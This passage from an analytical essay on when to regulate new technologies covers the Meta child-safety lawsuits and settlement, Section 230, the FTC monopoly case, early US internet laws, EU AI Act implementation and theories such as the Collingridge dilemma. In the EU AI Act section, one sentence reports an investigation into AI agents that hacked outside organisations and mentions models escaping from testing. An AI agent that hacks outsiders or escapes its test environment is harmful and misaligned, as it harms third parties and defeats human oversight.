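A jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before, finding under state consumer protection law that it had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children. Section 230 is a weaker defence against such claims because it covers content from others, and a company's statements about its own safety are its own content. On 7 August a judge also found that Meta had created a public nuisance, and ordered it to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers and to add safety measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court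 refused the one question Meta needed answered*, puts the New Mexico total at almost $950 million.

### An appeal before trial

Meta and TikTok tried to stop the federal cases before any reached a jury. A trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that Section 230 blocked some claims about particular features but had let many others proceed. The companies appealed immediately, although American litigants usually have to wait for a final judgment. A few kinds of order can be appealed sooner, including some that deny a government official immunity from being sued at all. Meta argued that Section 230 gives the same kind of immunity.

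In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected Meta's attempt to appeal early on 10 August. Meta had to show that the order settled the disputed question, that the question was separate from the merits of the case, and that an appeal after judgment would come too late to help. The court held that Meta failed all three tests. Gonzalez Rogers was willing to reconsider Section 230 later, and applying it meant examining the facts of each claim. Most importantly, Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a right to avoid being sued, so an appeals court can still correct a mistake after the trial.

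Supporters of Section 230 were alarmed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) points out that the same court had often called the provision an "immunity from suit", and the digital rights group EFF calls the result "absurd". Their concern is reasonable, since much of the provision's value to a small website is avoiding the cost of a trial. But a judge can still dismiss a case at the start under Section 230. Companies have lost the right to appeal immediately when the judge refuses. The court also did not decide the most important legal question, which is whether Section 230 covers addictive design.

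### The $17 billion settlement

The ruling cleared the way for a trial in Oakland that month. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first with claims under their consumer protection laws. Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the trial would also cover claims by all 29 states that Meta had violated the 1998 children's privacy law by collecting data from children under 13. The jury was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision.

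On 26 August, just over a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states. Tennessee, which was in the middle of its own trial against Meta, also settled. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so the payments would average less than 1% of that revenue a year.

The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to default daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on features such as "like" counts. According to the California Attorney General's Office, only a parent will be able to lift a block on overnight use. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to company data and report to a committee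 of state attorneys general. Most of these duties last ten years. Individuals cannot sue Meta for breaking the agreement, but families and school districts keep their existing claims.

One clause shows how competition limits what a single company will accept. Orlando Weekly reports that Meta owes only 70% of the money unless TikTok and YouTube also adopt one-hour daily limits, night-time restrictions and age checks, and make payments of their own. Meta will tighten its own time limits further only if they do. Teenagers who run out of time on Instagram can open TikTok, so if Meta acted alone, it would lose users without necessarily reducing their screen time. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that only Congress can make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

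These results are not all final, and a settlement sets no precedent. The table shows where the main cases stand.

| Case | Result | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million verdict, March 2026 | The trial judge refused to overturn it in June; both companies renewed their challenge in July |
| New Mexico v. Meta | $375 million verdict, then a $567 million order | Meta has said it will appeal |
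| Federal case by 29 states | Settlement, August 2026 | The judge has approved it |
| Nevada v. Meta | State court allowed the claims to proceed | Meta asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling in August |
| Buffalo shooting cases, New York | Dismissed in November 2026 | A lawyer for one victim's family is considering further action |

In its Supreme Court petition in the Nevada case, Meta argues that Section 230 and the First Amendment both bar claims about addictive design, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). A ruling could have resolved the question nationwide. But San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States* lists Nevada among the states that settled less than two weeks later, which may leave the justices with no live dispute to decide.

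Thousands of other suits continue, including about 3,300 in a single California state proceeding, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. If each of those ended like Kaley's, the companies would owe around $20 billion in total. Many are probably weaker, but the risk gives companies a strong reason to settle. The first trials in suits brought by school districts will not start before February 2027.

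### Where the design argument failed

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, arguing that addictive platforms had fed him racist material and helped radicalise him. New York's highest court dismissed the cases by four votes to three on 23 November 2026.

The majority decided the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation rather than Section 230. It held that the shooter's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies designed their platforms. The three dissenting judges would have let the cases continue. They noted that the shooter had described himself in his diary as an online "addict" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

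The decision leaves room for cases like Kaley's. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) highlights a footnote that limits the ruling to cases where the design allegedly harmed the attacker, not the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the outcome, had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. She was much less willing to hold companies responsible for one user's planned murders, partly because the plaintiffs accepted that racist content was a necessary part of the causal chain.

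Together, the rulings suggest that design claims work best when the harm comes directly from using the product. Such claims are much less useful to someone in Kenneth Zeran's position, who suffered because of what a stranger wrote.

### Why repeal has stalled

In December 2025, senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Other senators from both parties joined them. Leaders of the House committee responsible for Section 230 had published a similar draft in 2024 that would have ended it on 31 December 2025, but the draft did not advance.

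Both proposals use a deadline to press companies to negotiate. Section 230 now stays in force unless Congress acts, so companies that like it only have to block agreement on a change. Under a sunset clause, they would have to help write a replacement or lose the protection. But a deadline does not guarantee a serious review, as the ban on internet access taxes showed.

Members of both parties support ending the law, but they also have different complaints about platforms and may not agree on what should follow it. Many Republicans say platforms remove too much conservative speech, while many Democrats say they leave too much harmful material up. If members missed their own deadline, judges would have to work out online liability from the old rules for publishers and distributors, within the limits of the First Amendment. Opponents can cite FOSTA as a hurried change that harmed people it was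 not aimed at.

The bill has not become law. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, when Durbin also retires, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. The verdicts against Meta may have made the bill harder to pass, because companies can now point out that Section 230 does not protect them from every claim.

### Meta's lost monopoly

The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. In December 2020 it sued to undo both deals, arguing that Facebook had bought the companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The court dismissed the first complaint, the FTC filed a revised one, and the trial began in April 2025.

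Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025. The FTC could obtain an order only against a current or imminent violation, so it had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly. By then Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offered. When one of these services was unavailable, many users switched to another. Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which made Meta's market share too small for a monopoly.

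The court did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012 or 2016, or what Instagram might have become as a rival, so the ruling does not show that waiting was right because competition from TikTok solved the problem without a break-up. If users and advertisers had worse options in those years, TikTok's later success did not compensate them. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Even if it wins, separating companies that have shared staff, data and advertising systems for more than a decade will be much harder than blocking the Instagram purchase would have been in 2012.

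### Sales tax after *Wayfair*

The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, which ended the physical-presence rule, is the clearest success among these late corrections. Every state with a general sales tax now requires out-of-state online shops to collect it. Missouri was the last to start, in January 2023. Most of the tax gap between online and local shops therefore closed within five years.

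South Dakota wrote its law to survive a legal challenge. The law exempted sellers with less than $100,000 of sales and fewer than 200 transactions in the state each year, and it did not claim any tax for earlier years. The state had also joined an agreement that standardised tax rules and offered sellers free software. Amazon, by far the largest online shop and the biggest potential opponent, had little reason left to fight the law because in 2017 it had started collecting sales tax in every state that had one.

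Congress had failed for years to pass a law on remote sales tax, but states no longer needed one once the Court reversed its position. They soon made large marketplaces collect the tax for the small sellers who used them. But GAO reported in 2022 that businesses selling across the country struggled with thresholds and definitions that differed by state, and it suggested that Congress set common rules.

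### Why some corrections worked

These results depended more on whether the authorities could still reach the activity when they acted than on how long they had waited. The sales tax rule had stood the longest, yet it was the easiest to fix. An online shop cannot leave South Dakota without losing its customers there, and the state can easily check whether it charges tax. Sex trafficking advertisers, however, could move to a foreign website within days. The FTC could no longer prove that a monopoly existed, so it could not break one up.

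Acting late was also easier when someone could act without settling the whole policy. Judges and states changed the sales tax, and juries applied ordinary negligence and consumer protection law to Meta. Those laws had existed all along, but lawyers spent years working out which claims Section 230 left open. By contrast, repealing Section 230 requires a majority in Congress to agree on a replacement or accept the risk of having none. The EU started from an easier position because its legal protection for hosts had always come with conditions.

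Changes to product design fall somewhere in between. An auditor can check whether Instagram shuts off at midnight, but teenagers can switch to any competitor that stays open. Australia avoided that problem by regulating the main services together, though it has yet to show that children are better off.

Even the successful corrections did little about the past. South Dakota gave up any claim to tax from earlier years, which the Supreme Court counted among the points in the law's favour. Kaley won her case 14 years after she first used YouTube, and the award came too late to change how she had spent her childhood.

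## How have laws passed early in a technology's life fared?

Late corrections often failed or had serious drawbacks, but writing rules early is risky too. Legislators who act early have to guess how people will use a technology, and a bad guess can stay in force for decades. Between 1986 and 1998, before most Americans were online, Congress passed four laws on computers and the internet that relied on such guesses, and the resulting damage varied widely.

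### The indecency rules of 1996

Alongside Section 230, Congress passed Senator Exon's rules against exposing minors to indecent material online, which carried up to two years in prison. Lawmakers borrowed the idea of indecency from broadcasting. They also assumed websites could tell adults from children, so they gave a defence to publishers who checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card number.

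In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected both assumptions. It found that people rarely came across such material online by accident, whereas they might on the radio. It also found that there was no effective way to check ages in chat rooms or newsgroups, and that credit card checks cost too much for non-profit sites. Seven justices struck down the provisions. The other two would have kept them only for narrow situations, such as messages to someone the sender knew was a minor.

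The whole process took less than 17 months, and a judge blocked part of the law within a week of its signing. Congress had helped speed this up by including a clause that sent constitutional challenges to a special three-judge court and then directly to the Supreme Court. Its second attempt, a narrower 1998 law aimed at commercial websites, spent ten years in court and never took effect.

Age checks later became more practical. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages, and the majority noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. Part of the problem was that Congress had acted too early, and quick review by the courts limited the harm.

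### Email older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 addressed a gap in privacy law. Letters and ordinary telephone calls had strong legal protection, but electronic mail had no comparable federal standard, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986). A 1976 Supreme Court ruling on bank records also suggested that the Constitution might not protect files that another company held.

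Under the Act, investigators need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to get a message that an email provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, they can use a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard of proof, as long as they eventually notify the customer.

When Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, people dialled in and downloaded their email to their own computers. The committee reviewing the bill observed that providers often kept copies for about three months to protect against system failures. A message still on the server after six months therefore looked like a leftover business record, not private correspondence. After free webmail arrived, people began leaving years of email on providers' computers. Under the Act, an old email stored there has less protection than a printout in a desk drawer.

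The first effective fix came 24 years after the law passed, when the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that investigators had violated the Constitution by obtaining 27,000 of one suspect's emails without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the ruling cast doubt on the 180-day rule but did not remove it. The decision binds federal courts in only four states, but large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. In 2013, a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating emails older than 180 days differently from newer ones.

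Congress still did not repeal it. Fortune (2016) said in April that a bill requiring warrants for all email was likely to become law, and the House passed it that month by 419 votes to 0. The House passed it again in 2017, but the Senate never did. Some agencies had objected, notably the Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates financial fraud but cannot obtain warrants. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in 2026. In *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Warren Davidson's office, Senator Ron Wyden said that only an appeals court decision stood between the government and everyone's old emails.

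According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), Congress expected the Act to last one or perhaps two decades before it needed updating. The essay warns against leaving updates to judges, because the Supreme Court decided four major cases on police use of technology between almost five and more than nine years after the original search. In a fifth case, the company had changed its service so much that it could no longer answer the kind of warrant in dispute.

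The essay nonetheless concludes that the Act needs selective updates rather than replacement. That seems right, because if Congress had waited in 1986, email might have had little federal protection until *Warshak*, which would have been worse than protection that ran out after 180 days.

### Computer crime

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Legislators mostly had in mind outsiders who broke into important computers, like the teenager in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The Act mainly covered government and bank computers, and made it a crime to use one "without authorization" or to go beyond the access one had. Prosecutors soon used it to convict Robert Tappan Morris for the worm he released in 1988.

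In 1996 Congress extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean almost any device on the internet. The Act never defined "without authorization". This mattered little when an employer or administrator had to give each user access, but it mattered much more once everyone used websites with long terms of service. In 2008 prosecutors won a conviction against a Missouri woman over a fake MySpace profile used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. They argued that the woman's access was unauthorized because she had broken MySpace's terms. A judge overturned the conviction the next year because the same argument would have made many ordinary users criminals.

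Appeals courts disagreed for years about how to interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 35 years after Congress passed it. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that misusing access one already has is not a crime under the Act, because otherwise an employee who read the news on a work computer might be a criminal too. It left open whether a website's written terms can ever determine who has authorisation.

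### Children under 13

The sponsors of the 1998 children's privacy law were thinking of websites that got children to give their names and addresses, often in exchange for games or prizes. The law covers sites aimed at children under 13, and also general sites whose operators have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. The age was a compromise, and Ed Markey, who sponsored the House version, later said he had known 13 was too young.

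The knowledge test gave social networks a reason not to find out how old their users were. A network could ask for a birth date, accept whatever the child typed and have no duties to the child under the law. The law was meant to give parents more control, but it led many of them to help their children lie about their age. In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed American parents and found that 55% of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account. About three-quarters of these parents had helped to create it.

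Other parts of the law kept up better because Congress had left the details to the FTC. In 2013 the agency extended the definition of personal information to photographs, location data and the identifiers companies use to track people across websites. It revised its rules again in 2025. But it cannot change the age line or the knowledge test, which are in the statute. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to extend protection to everyone under 17 and tighten the test, but the House did not pass the bill before that Congress ended.

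### Competition under the Telecommunications Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was more ambitious, since it tried to reshape a whole market while its technology was changing. Digital technology was making it possible for the same wires to carry calls, television and data, and Congress wanted telephone and cable companies to compete with each other. The local telephone companies owned the lines into people's homes, so the Act required them to connect calls from rival companies and lease those companies parts of their networks. Congress left the details to the FCC, which carried out the policy through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

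Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won". An antitrust case broke up the AT&T telephone monopoly, but much of it has since merged back together, and a couple of national companies have absorbed most local cable operators. Telephone companies fought the leasing rules in court for eight years, and the FCC dropped the most important ones after losing a case in 2004.

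The essay attributes this mainly to market forces, but the Act also contributed. It removed the national limit of 40 radio stations per owner, and one company, Clear Channel, later owned more than 1,200.

For AI, Brookings recommends regulating how powerful companies behave rather than trying to define the technology. An expert agency would first require fair access to computing power, models and distribution. Safety evaluations, audits and antitrust enforcement would come second.

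The Act's history supports the advice about definitions. The Act distinguished "telecommunications services", which the FCC could regulate closely, from "information services", which it mostly could not. Broadband internet access could plausibly be either. The FCC first put it in the lightly regulated category, moved it out in 2015, put it back in 2017 and moved it out again in 2024. A court overturned the last change in January 2025. A rule about how network owners may treat other companies' traffic would not have required the FCC to decide which category broadband belonged in.

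The history is less encouraging about fair access. Congress had an expert agency enforce access to the main chokepoints, roughly as the essay now proposes, and the industry consolidated anyway. Contrary to the essay, safety oversight does not have to wait for open markets, because inspectors can test a model even if its developer refuses to sell access to competitors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the draft adapted a system of checks from EU product safety law. Manufacturers design products such as lifts and toys for a known purpose, and the draft similarly sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. It banned a few uses, required checks for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone.

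A model that can write essays, computer code and medical advice has no single purpose. ChatGPT's release caught policymakers working on the EU AI Act off guard, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and they added separate duties for general-purpose models. The negotiations were already well advanced. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that the member states agreed their position in December 2022, within days of the release, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

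The new duties are strictest for models with "systemic risk". As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This threshold could become outdated, as the 180-day rule did, because developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing time to answer. But the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also classify a model below it as having systemic risk.

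The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards companies needed were late and that the national authorities meant to supervise those companies were late too. Several countries had still not appointed their authorities when the amendments came out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

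The table shows the position in December 2026, based mainly on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Supporting staff knowledge of AI | Yes, since February 2025, in a weaker form after the amendments |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation and, for the riskiest, safety evaluations | Yes, since August 2025; models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
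| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Yes; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | No, not until 2 December 2027 |
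| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | No, not until 2 August 2028 |

The postponed high-risk rules come from the original 2021 design, while the duties that legislators added after ChatGPT are in force. So the delay is weak evidence that the EU misjudged the technology. The high-risk rules need detailed standards and supervisors in 27 countries. The duties for general-purpose models apply to far fewer companies, and the Commission's AI Office alone enforces them.

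The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

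The AI Act's 2021 design, which was based on product safety law, may still cause problems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Product safety law mostly applies when a company puts something on the market. Products such as lifts rarely harm outsiders before then, but an AI agent can do so during testing.

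Having a law in place also made it easier to respond to new harms. Legislators added the ban on sexual images, which was not in the 2024 Act, through the same amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The ban covers systems built to produce such images and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the amendments, whether safeguards are reasonable depends partly on the state of the art, so companies will have to do more as better methods appear. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

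### Early laws that aged better

Two laws on electronic signatures make an unusually close comparison. Utah passed the first in 1995, setting up a detailed scheme based on one kind of cryptography, with licensed companies to vouch for each signer's identity. Hardly anyone used it, and the state repealed it in 2006. In 2000 Congress passed the simpler E-SIGN Act, under which nobody can deny a contract or signature legal effect just because it is electronic. The Act does not prescribe a method, and it stops states from favouring one. It therefore applies equally well to signing with a finger on a phone screen, which few people did in 2000.

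Electronic signatures were easy to legislate, though, because almost nobody loses when they are valid. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, passed while credit bureaus were moving their files onto computers, is a harder test of early legislation. It lets people see and dispute what is in their files, and limits who can get them. It defines the companies it covers by what they do, which is to gather information about people for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. That allowed the FTC to use it in 2012 against Spokeo, a website that had marketed profiles, partly drawn from social networks, to employers. The law has not made credit files accurate. An FTC study published in 2013 found that about one in five consumers had an error on at least one report. Congress has also had to update the law, with major amendments in 1996 and 2003.

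The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was also broadly worded, but it aged badly because it left its central term undefined and violators could go to prison. Broad wording alone therefore does not explain why these other laws lasted. A vague standard is less dangerous in a rule about contracts, or in one that a regulator enforces with guidance and fines, than in a criminal law.

Precise numbers can work if someone other than the legislature can change them. The FTC could update its definition of personal information, and the European Commission can move the 10²⁵ threshold. Only Congress can change the 180-day rule or the age line of 13, and it has found this very hard even when almost nobody defended the original choice. Congress made none of the repairs to the four American laws passed between 1986 and 1998. Courts made three and the FTC made one.

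Rules that are easy to revise are also easier to weaken or delay. Job applicants in Europe will wait 16 months longer for protection from faulty hiring software, and companies that had prepared for the original August 2026 deadline paid for that work earlier than they needed to.

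## What does theory say about when to regulate?

The history so far doesn't support a simple rule about when to regulate. The FTC sued Meta too late to prove a monopoly, while Congress acted early on stored email and then never repealed its 180-day rule. Scholars described the difficulty of timing regulation before the commercial internet existed, and economists have recently built models of it with AI in mind. The models support conflicting policies, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful and what they can still undo once they know.

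### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

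Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time the damage became clear, so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too.

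Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict a new technology's effects, so he advised choosing whatever would be easiest to correct. This differs from the case for early regulation that people often cite his dilemma to support. A decision passes his test if people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if fixing it is inexpensive.

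Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. He preferred many small units to a few big ones, even if that meant losing some economies of scale, and wanted to keep several technical options available at once. He also warned that competition can narrow the options, because rivals may all try to improve the same design instead of exploring others.

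The same test works for rules. In the children's privacy law, the parts that Congress left to the FTC have been much easier to correct than the age cutoff.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of what might go wrong. In 1908, people who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. If they knew nothing about the future, they would have had no reason to prefer the correctable design. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and reliable prediction. He suggests only that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

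Croy is right that Collingridge cannot do without prediction. But a rough forecast is enough when mistakes are easy to correct. Letting an agency change a number in a rule takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if nobody knows whether the number will need to go up or down. Replacing large power stations with many small ones is expensive, so Croy's question is much harder to avoid in that case.

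Eguiluz and colleagues use the dilemma to defend the EU AI Act. They argue that it acts early but stays flexible, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before selling them. But their historical examples show that regulation can also work well when it comes late. The United States required rigorous drug trials after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, so the requirement came too late to help those victims. In 1959, when airlines had been flying for decades, an American or Canadian passenger had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The odds are now about 1 in 29 million, partly because of stricter rules.

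### The pacing problem

A related idea, the pacing problem, is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law and institutions can respond. Larry Downes argued in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only in small steps. Gary Marchant, a law professor, has pointed to two causes. Legislators write statutes around the technology of their own day, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to act. The 180-day email rule is an example of the first, and the long deadlock over a federal privacy law is an example of the second.

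The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem overlap, but they are not the same. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to do about cars. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* quotes Adam Thierer, who calls the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with an implicit case for controlling technologies while they are young. But Collingridge preferred decisions that can be corrected, which is not a case for early control.

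Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has questioned whether law simply lags behind technology. In her account, a new technology can cause several legal problems. It may call for a new rule, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for an old rule. For example, the New York courts were unsure how to apply defamation law to Prodigy and CompuServe, while the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came to cover too much once most people used websites. Often a new technology causes none of these problems because existing law deals with it well enough.

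The main criticism of the pacing problem is that courts and general statutes adapt without a new law. The internet offers some support for this, since lawyers used ordinary negligence law against Snapchat's speed filter and the FTC used a 1970 law on credit files against a website. But this adaptation was often slow, and courts took decades to correct the email rule and the computer crime law. Courts also cannot adapt the law when a statute has removed the claim, as Section 230 did.

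Environmental regulation has a better record of catching up. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that societies began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Those who wanted controls usually failed in their first attempt or two. But as the number of cars grew, the damage became harder to dispute, and engineers found cheaper ways to reduce it. In such cases control became easier with time, contrary to what Collingridge expected. Parson adds that this counts as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage before the rules are in place.

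Parson's most useful step is to treat knowledge and control as separate conditions. A new factory may use unfamiliar technology but emit familiar pollutants, so regulators know what to look for. Civilian nuclear power was much harder to understand in advance, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and nearly everyone agreed on strict precautions, so strong control made up for limited knowledge. Scientists knew even less about the dangers of gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s. They paused the work, assessed the risk and resumed with tighter laboratory rules.

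Parson found risks much harder to manage when the way they caused harm was new, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, or when it depended on how people reacted, as with smartphones. Parson puts AI in the hardest group, which includes technologies that are difficult even to define. The name "AI" covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at it can easily miss dangerous ones or catch harmless ones. The success with car pollution is therefore weak evidence that regulators can safely wait to regulate AI.

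### A worked example

A simple two-period example shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A legislature can regulate a new technology now or wait until everyone knows whether it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is p. The costs are as follows:

- **Acting now** costs c, for example because companies have to comply with the rule. If the technology proves harmless, the legislature ought to repeal the rule, but there is a chance s that it fails to. An unneeded rule that stays costs a further C.
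- **Waiting** costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful, people suffer harm h before the legislature acts. A larger harm H would follow, and a late rule can prevent only a share r of it, so they also suffer (1 − r)H.

Assuming that an early rule would prevent all of the harm, acting early is cheaper on average when

p[h + (1 − r)H] > c + (1 − p)sC

Suppose p = 0.1, h = 5, H = 100, c = 2 and C = 20. If an unneeded rule has an even chance of surviving, the right side is 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 11. The left side cannot exceed 0.1 × (5 + 100) = 10.5, so early action is not worthwhile even if a late rule could prevent none of the larger harm. If the unneeded rule has only a 0.1 chance of surviving, the right side falls to 3.8, and early action is worthwhile as long as r is below about 0.67.

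| Chance that an unneeded rule survives (s) | Expected cost of acting early | Early action pays if a late rule could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Less than 85% of the larger harm |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | Less than 67% |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | Less than 31% |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | Never pays |

People who argue about timing usually concentrate on p, the chance of harm. With s at 0.5, doubling p to 0.2 does make early action worthwhile if a late rule could prevent less than 55% of the larger harm. But making the rule easier to repeal has a similar effect, and legislators have more influence over their own rule than over whether the technology is dangerous. They can easily overestimate that influence, though, as they did with the ban on internet access taxes, which was meant to be temporary but became permanent.

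The example overstates the case for early action in one respect, since early rules often prevent less harm than intended. If the early rule prevented only half of the harm and nobody improved it later, then with s at 0.1 it would be worthwhile only if a late rule could prevent less than about 15% of the harm.

Both sides of the timing debate appeal to option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting to regulate preserves the option of having no rule, which is worth most when rules are hard to repeal. Restricting a technology preserves the option of not depending on it, which is worth most when harm is hard to reverse. Saying that a policy "keeps options open" is therefore a weak argument unless one also considers which option would be harder to get back.

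### Learning by waiting

In the worked example, the legislature learns the truth in the second period whatever it does. The published models contain a more careful account of learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will happen, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely.

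In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (long-run loss if stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors can safely switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

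Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors get stuck with the new technology, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. By their formula, the probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

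In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage is assumed to grow with capability, so faster improvement also makes the technology more dangerous sooner. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The result also depends on the assumption that, after a disaster, the damage in every sector exceeds the benefit. Where the damage does not exceed the benefit, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt sooner.

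In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about every sector. A cruder remedy is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others use it.

### Learning by use

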